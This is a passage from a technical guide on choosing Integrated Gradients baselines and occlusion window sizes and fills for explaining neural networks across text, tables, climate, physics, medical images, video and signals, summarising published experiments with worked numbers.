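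Zero baselines remain common. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses one with 50 steps to find which words lead Phi-3 models to classify a prompt as a test rather than real use. The researchers discarded the attributions of the instructions surrounding each prompt, so the remaining attributions no longer add up to the difference in score between the input and the baseline. Leaving the instructions unchanged in the baseline would be cleaner, because IG would then give them exactly zero attribution and the other attributions would add up to the whole difference.

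For text, a reasonable starting baseline sets the embeddings of the words in question to zero and leaves all markers and instructions in place, with about 300 steps. For models trained with masks, the mask token is also worth trying. If the two baselines give different results for the most important words, occluding single words avoids using points between embeddings.

### Tables

In a table, zero means something different in each column. It may be an impossible height, a common number of children or a fatal blood-sugar level. Standardising the columns makes zero the average of each column, which is a better baseline but still misleading for skewed data. If five card payments are 10, 12, 15, 18 and 945, their mean is 200 and their median is 15. A payment of 150 is 50 below the mean and 135 above the median. If larger payments raise a fraud model's score, the attribution for this payment is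 negative with the mean as the baseline and positive with the median.

Haug, Zürn and colleagues compared six baselines on five tables in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021). The tables ranged from 11 columns about criminal defendants to 561 columns of motion-sensor data. They used four attribution methods, including IG on a network with one hidden layer. They then replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured how much worse the model classified the data.

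No baseline was best everywhere. Samples of training data, a constant, a blurred copy of the row and Gaussian noise around the input all did well on average. Uniform noise and the maximum-distance baseline often did little or no better than a random one. Uniform noise had done well on photographs, but in a table it can pair an age of 19 with 40 years of employment. Haug and colleagues suggest that attributions are more useful when the baselines are closer to the data's real distribution.

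This fits the result for training samples, but the other results need careful interpretation. The researchers had standardised the continuous columns, so a constant of zero was the average case, and its good result doesn't support using zeros with raw data. Blurring mixes neighbouring columns, whose order in a table is arbitrary, so they averaged over 1,000 random orders and got almost the same result as for a constant. Gaussian noise may do well simply because it is centred on the row being explained, which makes IG resemble a plain gradient, and a plain gradient can rank features adequately in such a small network. The researchers instead think it works because many natural quantities follow a normal distribution.

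### Categories and correlated columns

Haug and colleagues point out that for a category coded as 0, 1, 2 or 3, the value 0 is just another category. Integer codes also make IG's path from 0 to 3 pass through categories 1 and 2.

One-hot coding gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the rest. An all-zero baseline then describes someone who belongs to no category, and the training data contains no such person. Suppose a linear model's coefficients are 0 for employed, 2 for unemployed and 1 for retired. In a second model, all three coefficients are 5 higher and the constant term is 5 lower. The two models give each person the same score, because exactly one column is always 1. But with an all-zero baseline, an unemployed person's "unemployed" column gets an attribution of 2 in the first model and 7 in the second.

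With an employed person as the baseline, the second model's attributions are −5 for the "employed" column and 7 for the "unemployed" column, which add up to 2, as in the first model. The remedy is to use a real category in the baseline and report one total for all the columns that encode the variable.

Correlated columns cause a similar ambiguity. If two columns always hold the same value, a model that doubles the first and a model that adds the two make identical predictions. Whatever realistic baseline the user chooses, IG gives all the credit to the first column in the doubling model and splits it equally between the columns in the adding model. Reporting a single total for the pair or removing duplicate columns before training solves this. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes a study of monsoon weather that removed features until no two had a correlation of 0.5 or more.

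Points on the line between two realistic rows can also break a relationship between columns. Suppose one person is 1.6 m tall, weighs 51.2 kg and has a body mass index (BMI) of 20, and another is 2.0 m tall, weighs 120 kg and has a BMI of 30. At the midpoint, the BMI column is 25, but the height and weight imply 26.4. Column-by-column medians and random mixtures of rows can produce much larger mismatches.

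The nearest approved applicant is an attractive baseline for explaining why an applicant was refused a loan, because only the columns in which the two differ can receive attribution. The user has to put the columns on a common scale before measuring distance. Using several neighbours is safer than using one, which may be unusual. There is little comparative evidence for this choice of baseline. The best-supported starting point for tables is a sample of complete training rows, or of rows with the other outcome if the question is why the model gave one outcome rather than the other.

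### Weather, climate and other signals

In scientific data, even the unit affects what a baseline of zeros means. In a temperature map, zeros mean the freezing point of water everywhere if the unit is Celsius, but absolute zero if it is kelvin. A location at 15°C differs from the baseline by 15 units in Celsius and 288 in kelvin.

The average for the place and season is usually a more informative baseline than the average for the whole year. If January averages 2°C and the whole year averages 10°C, a January day at 8°C is 6 degrees above the January average but 2 degrees below the yearly one, so the sign of its attribution depends on which average is used. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* lists a daily climatological average, a reference forecast and another member of a forecast ensemble as candidates. Averages can be unrealistic here too. The average of many days with storms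 in different places is a broad area of slightly low pressure with no storm in it.

Comparing two real years can show what a network ignores. Mamalakis and colleagues used four baselines for their 2022 temperature map. One was the 2025 map, which contained a strong pattern from the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, an irregular warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific. The two maps differed sharply there, yet the region got little attribution, which suggests that the network had learned to treat the oscillation as chance variation. With the 1850–1880 average as the baseline, the high latitudes also got little attribution, although they had warmed a great deal. The researchers suspect that temperatures there vary too much from year to year to be a reliable guide. These small attributions are informative because the input and the baseline differ so much in those regions.

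Mamalakis and colleagues also advise using the same baseline when comparing attribution methods. Some methods, such as multiplying the input by its gradient, have a zero baseline built in. Comparing their maps with IG maps that use a climatological average as the baseline would mix the effect of the baseline with the effect of the method.

For signals recorded over time, an average is a useful baseline only if the recordings are aligned. Two identical waves half a cycle apart average to a flat line. Heartbeats aligned at the same point in the cycle have a meaningful average, but ordinary brain recordings usually don't. For unaligned signals, the two baselines from the study of depression, a flat line and matched noise, are sensible starting points.

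### Particle collisions

In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) studied a network that searches simulated particle collisions for a hypothetical heavy quark. The network's inputs include momenta, masses and angles. They argue against an all-zero baseline because some of these quantities can't be zero, an angle of zero is a specific direction, and the zero vector generally doesn't describe any physical object.

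Physicists want to know what distinguishes a collision that produced the new particle from the far more common background collisions. The researchers therefore used about 20 simulated collisions from each of ten background processes as baselines, 200 in all. They averaged the IG attributions over these baselines and over 5,000 collisions containing the new particle. In a second version, they weighted each background process by how often it occurs.

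The total momentum across the beam ranked first with every baseline. But the momentum of the detected lepton and the missing energy were not among the top features with the zero baseline, although the researchers expected both to be high for such a heavy particle. To test the rankings, they retrained the network on only the top-ranked features. Features chosen with background baselines gave higher accuracy than those chosen with the zero baseline until the network had about 15 features. Accuracy levelled off at around 12 features. Weighting the processes improved the results slightly.

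Retraining shows which features are useful for the task, but the original network may have relied on others. Many of the features overlap, and an ordinary removal test showed no clear pattern. Bardhan and colleagues also didn't try a single average background collision, so the benefit may come more from moving away from zero than from using 200 baselines. Still, background samples match the physicists' question and take little extra work, so they are a good default whenever a scientific model separates a rare signal from a known background.

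### Medical images and the healthy counterfactual

Some diseases appear in the data as low values. In oesophageal manometry, which records pressure in the gullet during swallowing, absent contractions give low readings. A collapsed lung can leave a dark area on a chest X-ray. With a baseline of zeros, such areas get little or no attribution because their values are close to the baseline, a problem called baseline blindness.

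*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* proposes a healthy version of the same patient's image as the baseline. The technical name is a counterfactual, an altered input that leads to a different prediction. It should have a neutral score for the disease, look realistic and stay close to the original. The researchers created these images in two ways:

- A variational autoencoder compresses the image into a short code and can rebuild the image from it. The method adjusts the code step by step until the classifier gives the rebuilt image a 99% probability of being healthy, or until it has taken 50 steps.
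- A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, starts from a noisy copy of the original and cleans it up while steering it towards the healthy class. It doesn't consult the classifier being explained. A final step restores areas that changed only slightly.

With a perfect healthy version, IG would give credit only to the diseased area. For an imperfect baseline b and a perfect one x*, the researchers prove that

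‖IG(x; b) − IG(x; x*)‖ ≤ C × ‖b − x*‖

where C depends on how large the classifier's gradients are and how quickly they change. This limits the worst possible error. It doesn't guarantee that the closer of two baselines gives the better map.

They tested the idea on 80 manometry images, 263 chest X-rays and 277 brain scans with tumours, all with the diseased area outlined. One of their measures is the share of attribution outside the outline, and a lower share is better.

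| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred copy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 50 random training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mean of all normal images | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| One random normal image | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 50 random normal images | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Healthy version, diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Healthy version, autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

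The generated versions also scored higher than other people's normal images in most comparisons of how well high attributions pick out the diseased pixels. In manometry, the autoencoder's versions scored 0.32, but the diffusion model's scored 0.23, slightly below the 0.24 for 50 normal images. Zeros scored 0.19. Other people's images differ from the patient's in anatomy as well as disease, so IG also assigns attribution to healthy tissue. Using 50 generated versions instead of one made little difference.

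The gains are fairly consistent but modest, especially for chest X-rays, where 85% of the attribution still falls outside the outline and a simple blur does almost as well. Zeros were already a good baseline for the brain scans, because the tumours are mostly bright, and did better there than any set of normal images.

Like the test of GANMEX, the outline measure favours generated baselines, because IG gives little credit wherever the baseline matches the input. Suppose a classifier had learned to recognise a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. If the generator left the drain in the healthy version, IG would give the drain no credit. The map would then agree with the doctors' outline but hide the classifier's reliance on the drain.

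The researchers partly address this by using the raw difference between the input and its healthy version as a map. Between 87% and 97% of this map's weight fell outside the outline, so the classifier's gradients contribute to the better result. They also tried removing pixels in order of attribution, but set these tests aside because the results depended on the replacement values. Even a map with no attribution outside the outline didn't reliably score well, perhaps because the classifiers use information from elsewhere in the image.

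### Dependence on the generator

The healthy versions varied widely in quality. The researchers used the classifier's internal features to measure how far each set of images was from real healthy ones.

| Images compared with real healthy ones | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other real healthy images | 52 | 21 | 16 |
| Diseased images | 1,038 | 414 | 1,240 |
| Healthy versions, diffusion model | 599 | 348 | 814 |
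| Healthy versions, autoencoder | 443 | 388 | 291 |

For chest X-rays, neither generator brought the images much closer to healthy ones, which may explain the small gain. For brain scans, the autoencoder got much closer to healthy images than the diffusion model did, but the attributions were about equally good. So distance from healthy images is only a rough guide to how well a baseline will work. In a more controlled test, the researchers added artificial tumours to healthy scans, which made the original scan a perfect baseline. The attributions got gradually worse as they moved the baseline away from the original scan.

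Training the autoencoder took between 28 and 65 minutes on one NVIDIA L40S, and training the diffusion model took 11 to 41 hours. Generating a healthy version of an image then took at most about 2.4 seconds on average. Checking the images takes more work, because a generator can remove a healthy structure or leave part of the disease behind, and either mistake changes the attributions.

When no trusted generator is available for a medical network, a reasonable start is a set of normal images, aligned with the patient's where possible, plus a plain baseline whose brightness differs from that of the disease. A generated healthy version of the patient's image is worth the extra work when the disease appears as something missing and a specialist can inspect the result. Attributions from an ordinary baseline are still needed in that case, because they can highlight a drain or label that the generator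 left in place.

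## Choosing the size and stride of the occlusion window

Occlusion requires the user to choose how much of the input to cover at a time. A small window may leave other evidence for the same prediction visible, in which case the score hardly changes. A large window removes more of the evidence, but the drop in score is the combined effect of covering everything under the window, so it shows only roughly where the evidence was.

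### Redundant evidence

The function f = max(x₁, x₂) is a simple case of redundancy. At the input (1, 1) with a fill value of zero, covering either feature alone leaves the score at 1, so each gets an attribution of 0, even though covering both lowers the score to 0. In a photograph, x₁ and x₂ might be a dog's two ears, either of which is enough for the classifier to recognise the dog.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains what a larger window adds by separating the effects of single features from their interactions. Occluding one feature measures only that feature's own effect. Occluding a patch measures each feature's own effect plus every interaction among the features in the patch. An interaction here is the drop in the model's output from covering the features together minus the sum of the drops from covering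 them separately.

| Function and input | Drop from covering x₁ | Drop from covering x₂ | Drop from covering both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3) | 6 | 6 | 6 | −6 |

For the maximum, the interaction is the entire effect, and occluding one feature at a time never measures it. For the product, the interaction is negative because adding the separate drops counts the same 6 points twice.

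The patch result also shows the limits of a larger window. All the features in the patch share one number, so the user can't tell which of them mattered. That number also excludes interactions with features outside the patch. If the dog's ears are 100 pixels apart, a 50-pixel window can't cover both at any stride.

Ancona and colleagues measured how well single-feature attributions predict joint effects. They removed random sets of features from 1,000 inputs per dataset, with 100 sets of each size, and correlated the change in score with the sum of the features' separate attributions. The correlation was necessarily perfect for single features and fell as the sets grew. For simple models, it was still fairly high for medium-sized sets. So adding up the results of small windows is a poor substitute for running a large one, at least on complex models.

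### How a large window spreads credit

Suppose a model's score is 10 times the brightness of one pixel in a row, and that pixel has a brightness of 1. A black window five pixels wide slides along the row one pixel at a time. The score drops by 10 whenever the window covers the pixel and otherwise stays the same.

With Captum's averaging over overlapping windows, the important pixel gets 10, its immediate neighbours get 8, and pixels further out get 6, 4, 2 and then 0. Nine pixels receive credit, although eight of them have no effect on the score. Some implementations instead record each drop at the centre of the window, which gives five pixels a value of 10 and the rest 0. In both cases the spread grows in proportion to the window's size. A stride of one pixel makes the map look smooth but doesn't make it sharper.

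The attributions in this example add up to 50, five times the actual drop, because the window is five pixels wide. For square windows the factor is the window's area. Totals from maps with different window sizes are therefore not comparable.

### The tennis ball experiment

*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020), the main controlled study of window size, tested how much attribution maps depend on their settings. The study made two images of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a tennis ball on a plain black background, and ran occlusion on both with windows of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels. One ball was 19 pixels wide and the other 84. The shares and widths in the table follow from these sizes.

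| Window | Largest share of the 84-pixel ball it can cover | Map for the 84-pixel ball | Width of the area in which the window touches the 19-pixel ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | Blank | 23 |
| 17 | 5% | Blank | 35 |
| 29 | 15% | Blank | 47 |
| 41 | 30% | Visible | 59 |
| 53 | 51% | Visible | 71 |

For the large ball, the three smaller windows gave blank maps because the classifier could still recognise the ball from the part left in view. For the small ball, the highlighted region grew with the window and became larger than the ball. No tested window suits both images, and a user who doesn't know the size of the relevant object can choose a window that is too small or too large.

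Part of the blankness probably comes from using probability as the score. The classifier gave the large ball a probability of 0.998, which corresponds to a lead of about 6.2 logits if only one other class competes. Covering part of the ball might cut that lead by 2 logits, a substantial loss of evidence, but the probability would still be 0.985. A map of logits could show a clear pattern where a map of probabilities is almost empty, so it's worth trying before enlarging the window.

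Part of the inflation comes from how Bansal and colleagues drew the map. A 53-pixel window that stays inside the image can move only 171 pixels along each axis. They stretched the grid of results to the full 224 pixels, which makes regions about 1.3 times wider and pushes off-centre ones towards the edges. Padding the image before sliding the window avoids the distortion, and so does plotting each result at the window's true position.

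### The sweep over 1,735 photographs

The same researchers then used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that four networks all classified correctly. Two of the networks were ordinary versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and the other two were robust versions, trained to withstand small adversarial changes to the pixels. The stride was always 3.

They compared the map from a 29-pixel window with the maps from the other four sizes, using a structural similarity measure that gives identical maps a score of 1. They also measured localisation error to test whether the map picks out the main object. In the table, the number after ± is the standard deviation of each photograph's error across window sizes, averaged over all the photographs.

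| Network | Similarity to the 29-pixel map | Localisation error, windows of 5 to 53 | Localisation error, windows of 52 to 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.62 | 0.34 ± 0.22 | 0.35 ± 0.09 |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 0.65 | 0.33 ± 0.17 | 0.35 ± 0.04 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.42 ± 0.28 | 0.46 ± 0.12 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.69 | 0.35 ± 0.21 | 0.37 ± 0.07 |

Over the wide range of windows, the error for a single photograph varied by more than half of its average value. Robust training made gradient-based maps much more stable in this study, but did little to make occlusion maps more similar. The researchers suggest that these networks had learned to withstand changes to individual pixels but not the removal of a whole patch.

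The ordinary ResNet-50 had the most similar maps across window sizes but the least stable localisation, possibly because blank maps resemble one another. For a photograph filled by a white fence, even the 53-pixel window hardly changed the score, so the maps were nearly empty at every size. High similarity between window sizes is reassuring only if occlusion changes the score noticeably.

Changing the window by a single pixel left the maps looking almost the same, with similarities of 0.92 and 0.96 for the ordinary networks, but the localisation error still varied by 0.09 and 0.12, about a quarter of its average. (These figures are from the paper's table. Its text gives the variation as about 10% of the average.) Localisation tests usually discard the weak parts of a map and draw a box around the largest region that remains. A change in the map that is hardly visible by eye can join or separate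 two regions, which changes the box a great deal.

Averages over a dataset can hide this instability. Suppose a small window gives an error of 0.2 for one photograph and 0.8 for another, and a large window gives the reverse. The average error is 0.5 for both windows, but each gives a good map for only one of the photographs. Bansal and colleagues found that the variation in single maps did not show up in the dataset averages that papers usually report. Equal benchmark scores for two window sizes are therefore weak evidence that the sizes are interchangeable for a particular image.

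### Sizes that other researchers preferred

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) tried windows of 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels on a photograph of a cat and a dog, with "tiger cat" as the class to explain. They preferred 35 by 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. This judgement about appearance on a single example doesn't show that the 35-pixel map described the network more accurately than the others.

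"Grad-CAM" compared occlusion maps with the maps from its own method, which may also have been a reason to use a fairly large window. The method builds its map from the last convolutional layer, which has a resolution of only 14 by 14 cells in the network used, so each cell corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. A 35-pixel window blurs the occlusion map to a similar coarseness, which makes the two maps easier to match.

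Ancona and colleagues occluded one photograph with grey squares, trying several sizes. The attributions concentrated on the main subject only with the larger squares, probably because the small ones left too much of the subject visible, as with the tennis ball. But a map that concentrates on the subject isn't necessarily more faithful, because the network may also have used the background.

A 35-pixel window is 16% as wide as a 224-pixel image and covers 2.4% of its area. Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, use the same proportion, with a 5-pixel window on images 32 pixels wide. They found that networks under strong pressure to use few layers relied on evidence spread across the image, while less constrained networks relied on object parts such as a dog's face. A second window size would help check this finding, because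 a small window may miss evidence that is redundant over a larger area.

All of these comparisons used convolutional networks, and the tests of several window sizes used designs that are now about a decade old. The preferred sizes may not suit a vision transformer, which divides the image into square patches and processes each one as a unit. If the patches are 16 pixels wide, a 29-pixel window overlaps between four and nine of them, most only partly. A 32-pixel window aligned with the patches and moved in steps of 16 always covers four whole patches, which makes the results at different positions easier to compare.

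### Stride, overlap and cost

For an image d pixels wide, a window p pixels wide and a stride of s, the number of window positions in each direction is

⌊(d − p) / s⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. A square image needs the square of this number of model runs, plus one for the original image. With a 29-pixel window on a 224-pixel image, the numbers are:

| Stride | Positions in each direction | Model runs |
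|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 38,416 |
| 3 | 66 | 4,356 |
| 5 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 20 | 400 |
| 15 | 14 | 196 |
| 29 | 7 | 49 |

Increasing the stride from 3 to 15 cuts the computation by a factor of 22. A network that processes 1,000 images a second then needs about a fifth of a second per map instead of about four seconds. The stride matters more when each window position needs several runs. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, fill each window with several samples from a generative network and average the results. One image took up to half an hour on a single graphics card of the time. They estimate that a longer stride and other approximations could reduce this to a couple of minutes.

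A long stride gives less precise positions, and it may leave a small object that no window covers completely. A window of width p covers an object of width d entirely from p − d + 1 starting points in each direction, so the stride must be no larger than this to guarantee that at least one window covers the whole object. For a 19-pixel ball and a 29-pixel window, the largest such stride is 11. With a stride of 15, the best-placed window may miss a few columns of the ball, which is probably harmless. With a stride of 29, the boundary between two windows may run through the middle of the ball, and if the classifier can recognize the ball from half of it, neither window lowers the score.

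Windows that don't fit evenly also leave an uncovered strip at the edge of the image. Seven 29-pixel windows side by side cover 203 pixels of a 224-pixel width. Adding a final window flush with the edge covers the rest.

A stride of a quarter to half the window's width is sensible for most maps. At half the width, most pixels fall under two windows in each direction. Shorter strides mainly make the map smoother, and the extra runs are usually more useful for trying a second window size.

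### Signals

For a signal recorded over time, the user chooses how many consecutive samples and how many channels the window covers. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* uses windows of 50 samples and a stride of 25 on one channel at a time. At 200 samples a second, each window lasts a quarter of a second. A segment of 19 channels and 400 samples gives 15 positions per channel, or 285 model runs in total.

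The researchers justify the length as a compromise, because a long window obscures when the evidence occurs and a short one may not disturb patterns that extend over time. They did not compare it with other lengths. In a preliminary analysis, attributions over time were unstable across subjects and training runs, so they averaged over time and reported each channel's importance.

Redundancy could explain some of this instability. A quarter-second window covers two and a half cycles of a 10 Hz brain rhythm, but if the rhythm continues throughout the two-second segment, the network can still detect it in the remaining seven-eighths. The same window covers only a quarter of a cycle of a 1 Hz rhythm. Nearby electrodes also record much of the same activity, so another channel may still contain the evidence.

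The best window length therefore depends on the question. A window used to locate a brief event, such as a spike, should be slightly longer than the event. To test whether a continuing rhythm matters, it would be better to filter that frequency out of the whole segment. If the user needs only one number per channel, they can cover each whole channel in turn, which takes 19 runs instead of 285 and includes interactions between different moments on the same channel. Covering groups of neighbouring electrodes would also account for redundancy between channels.

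### Words, sentences and passages

In text, the natural windows are units of meaning. Covering a single token may leave half a word, which changes the text in a way that has little to do with the missing part. Covering whole words avoids this, but a long prompt often repeats information. If a film review reads "The plot was dull. I was bored throughout," removing "dull" may barely change a sentiment score because "bored" remains.

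Occluding one word at a time is enough when each word contributes independently to the output. Ancona and colleagues found this in a very shallow network that classifies film reviews, where the sum of the word attributions predicted the effect of removing almost any number of words together. The same probably won't hold for a large language model, because the effect of each word depends on the words around it.

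For a prompt of 1,000 words in 50 sentences and five passages, covering one unit at a time takes 1,000 runs by word, 50 by sentence or five by passage. With only five passages, the user can test every combination in 31 runs. Suppose a model answers a question from five retrieved documents, two of which contain the answer. Removing either one leaves the score unchanged, as in the example of max(x₁, x₂), but removing both lowers it, which shows that they matter. The user can also test combinations of sentences by limiting them to pairs, which takes 1,225 runs.

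It works well to occlude whole passages first, both alone and in combination, and then divide the ones that matter into sentences and words. The other passages can stay in place while a passage is divided, unless they repeat its evidence. Any that do have to be removed first, or no sentence will appear to matter.

### Several window sizes side by side

Yi and colleagues used 8-pixel windows throughout their experiments but found that the most useful size varied between images. They advise trying several sizes to suit the object. For a photograph of a dowitcher, a wading bird, larger windows made it easier to see that the classifier relied on the beak and face.

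Very small windows work badly with realistic fills because a generative network can fill in a single pixel with almost its original colour, so the score hardly changes. A larger patch is harder to predict, and replacing it removes more information. The smallest usable window therefore depends partly on the fill.

Comparing window sizes can also show how the evidence is arranged. Suppose that covering a 40-pixel square lowers the score by 0.6, while covering any one of its four 20-pixel quarters lowers it by 0.05. The four smaller drops add up to 0.2, so the other 0.4 comes from interactions between the quarters, probably because they contain redundant evidence. If covering one quarter alone had lowered the score by 0.55, the evidence would be concentrated there and the smaller window would be the better choice.

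Each map needs its own colour scale because a larger window tends to produce larger drops. Printing the largest drop next to each map keeps readers from mistaking a pattern with a maximum drop of 0.01 for an important one.

### Coarse-to-fine search

A user can save runs by starting with large windows and dividing only those that most affect the output. On a 224-pixel image, the user might begin with four squares of 112 pixels, keep the two that lower the output most when covered, and divide each into four. Repeating this down to 14 pixels takes 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 runs, compared with 256 for a full grid of 14-pixel squares.

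Starting with large windows and dividing only those that change the score saves computation, but it can miss regions that matter. If there is a dog in each half of the photograph, covering either one may leave the score unchanged, and the search then won't divide any square. A large window can also contain evidence for the class and evidence against it, whose effects on the score cancel.

Reversing the test helps when regions are redundant. The user covers everything except one region and checks how much of the score remains. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), keeping only x₁ or only x₂ gives a score of 1, so each is sufficient although neither is necessary. But most of the input is now fill, and the network may respond unpredictably to such an unusual image.

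### Segments that follow objects

A square window rarely matches the shape of an object. The attribution method LIME instead divides the image into segments of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It then covers many random combinations of segments and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. Because it covers many segments at once, it sometimes hides redundant ones together.

Using segments still requires choosing a size, because the number of segments determines how large they are. Dividing a 224-pixel image into 50 segments gives each one about the area of a 32-pixel square. With 150 segments, the equivalent square is 18 pixels wide. Bansal and colleagues found that LIME's average insertion score varied 130 times as much with the number of segments as with the random seed, which determines the combinations of segments LIME uses.

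Segment maps can also look more stable than they are. In the same study, maps from different random seeds had very similar outlines but different values. The researchers attribute the similar outlines to the segmentation, which imposes the same borders on every map. Segments are a good choice when object boundaries matter to the reader, but the user should still try at least two segment counts.

### Windows that follow motion

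In video, the simplest window is a block that stays in the same place for several frames. A moving object soon leaves it. Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, move the window with the object instead:

1. They place a regular grid of points on the first frame and put a square window around each point.
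2. They estimate the motion in the video and move each point from frame to frame accordingly.
3. They combine each window with the three others whose movements are most similar, so that a single run can cover several parts of the same object.
4. They run the network on the covered video and record the score.

Each video of 112 by 112 pixels had either 196 windows of 16 pixels, placed at points 8 pixels apart, or 784 windows of 8 pixels, placed at points 4 pixels apart. The table compares these moving windows with a fixed block. Each number is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

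| Network and dataset | Fixed block | Moving windows |
|---|---|---|
| R3D, UCF101 | 0.424 | 0.489 |
| R(2+1)D, UCF101 | 0.419 | 0.507 |
| R3D, Kinetics-700 | 0.261 | 0.282 |
| R(2+1)D, Kinetics-700 | 0.301 | 0.312 |
| SlowFast, Kinetics-400 | 0.047 | 0.076 |
| TimeSformer, Kinetics-400 | 0.003 | 0.069 |

Moving windows did better than the fixed block in every case. On UCF101, they also placed the highest attribution on the person performing the action more often, raising the hit rate from 0.52 to 0.68 for R3D and from 0.60 to 0.75 for R(2+1)D. TimeSformer, the only transformer in the comparison, had the lowest score with the fixed block, which is another reason not to assume that settings from convolutional networks will carry over to transformers.

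The moving window may have done better partly because it lasted longer, not only because it followed the motion. The fixed block covered only half of the frames, while a moving window normally lasts for the whole video. An object visible in 16 frames is still visible in eight after the fixed block has covered the others, and those eight may be enough for the network. Testing a fixed window that lasted for all the frames would have separated the effect of motion from that of duration. Combining windows added little on most of the networks. For R3D on UCF101, it raised the score from 0.482 to 0.489.

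The method also has no separate window for an object that enters the scene later, because all of its windows start in the first frame.

A faster version by Uchiyama and colleagues estimates each drop from the gradient at the original video instead of running the network again. With 196 windows, it reduced the time per video from 0.73 to 0.30 seconds. On UCF101 its combined score was lower than the full method's, at 0.428 for R3D, but it pointed to the person more accurately. The estimate treats the network as linear near the input, so it leaves out the interactions that a larger window is supposed to capture. When evidence is redundant, the gradient may be zero, and the fast version can miss the effect at any window size.

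### A procedure for choosing the size

The evidence doesn't support a universal window size, so the safest approach is to test a few sizes on each type of input. The numbers below are for an object about 80 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image.

1. **Measure what you want to locate.** Use its size after the image has been resized for the network. For a signal, measure the length of the event. For text, decide whether you need to identify a word, a sentence or a passage.
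2. **Cover the whole object once by hand.** The drop in score is the reference for the later steps. If the score hardly changes, look for evidence elsewhere, such as a second object or the background, before adjusting the window.
3. **Try about four sizes.** A quarter, a half, one and one and a half times the object's width gives windows of 20, 40, 80 and 120 pixels. With a stride of a quarter of the window, these take 1,681, 361, 64 and 16 runs. The total of 2,122 is about half the cost of a single map with a 29-pixel window and a stride of 3. Most of it comes from the smallest window, so adding larger ones costs very little.
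4. **Compare the largest drop at each size with the reference.** If the small windows show almost nothing, switch from probabilities to logits and look again. If they still show nothing, the evidence is probably redundant or spread out.
5. **Choose the smallest window that produces a substantial drop.** Half of the reference drop is a reasonable threshold, though no experiment has established it. If only the largest windows reach it, report the finding at that scale and don't interpret finer details.
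6. **Change the chosen size slightly.** For a 40-pixel window, try 36 and 44 as well. Rely only on regions that stay important in all three maps, particularly if a program will turn the map into boxes or rankings.
7. **Test combinations if parts of the input repeat one another.** Cover both dogs, both passages or several neighbouring electrodes together. A larger square can't replace this step when the repeated evidence is far apart.

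## Choosing what replaces the occluded region

In occlusion, a region's attribution is the drop in score when that region is covered. Some of that drop may come from the fill rather than the lost information, because the fill can look unlike anything in the network's training data. For example, a grey square on a photograph of a forest hides some trees but also adds four sharp edges.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) gives an example where the second cause seems to dominate. ResNet-50 assigned a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832 for the correct class. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 0.391, while greying out the background and leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003. The background may contain some evidence for the class, such as rails, but hardly more than the car does.

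### How the mix changes as the window grows

Suppose that covering a 40-pixel object completely lowers the network's output by 0.5 through lost information, while covering a quarter of it lowers the output by only 0.05 because the rest is still visible. Suppose also that the network's reaction to the grey fill lowers the output by another 0.005 for every 100 pixels of grey.

| Window width | Lost information | Reaction to the fill | Total drop | Share due to the fill |
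|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 29% |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 14% |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 39% |

The drop is most trustworthy when the window just covers the object. A larger window removes no more of the object but adds more grey. Real networks won't follow this rule so neatly, but their reaction to the fill can be large. Agarwal and Nguyen slid a 53-pixel window over 1,000 photographs. At positions outside the object's bounding box, the probability changed by an average of 0.09 with a grey fill and 0.04 with a realistic one. Some of the 0.09 may reflect real evidence in the surroundings, but the difference between the two figures probably comes mostly from the fill.

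Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, estimate separately, for a whole dataset, how much accuracy is lost because information is removed and how much because of the blur itself. They blur the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest and measure the loss of accuracy, then do the same for the lowest-ranked pixels. The second loss should come mostly from the blur itself, because those pixels contain little that the network needs. High-ranked and low-ranked pixels form different patterns, so Brocki and Chung correct for the difference with masks taken from unrelated photographs. For ResNet-50, the estimated effect of the blur was small enough that they could still rank four attribution methods and distinguish them from a random order. The estimate assumes that the effect of the blur depends on the shape of the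 mask and, on average, not on the photograph under it.

### Grey, black and the mean colour

A plain colour takes the least compute, since each window needs only one run of the model. For a standard ImageNet network, grey and the mean colour are the same fill. Black usually contrasts more with a photograph than grey does. In a brain scan, where much of the frame is black, a black square can disappear into the background or look like healthy tissue.

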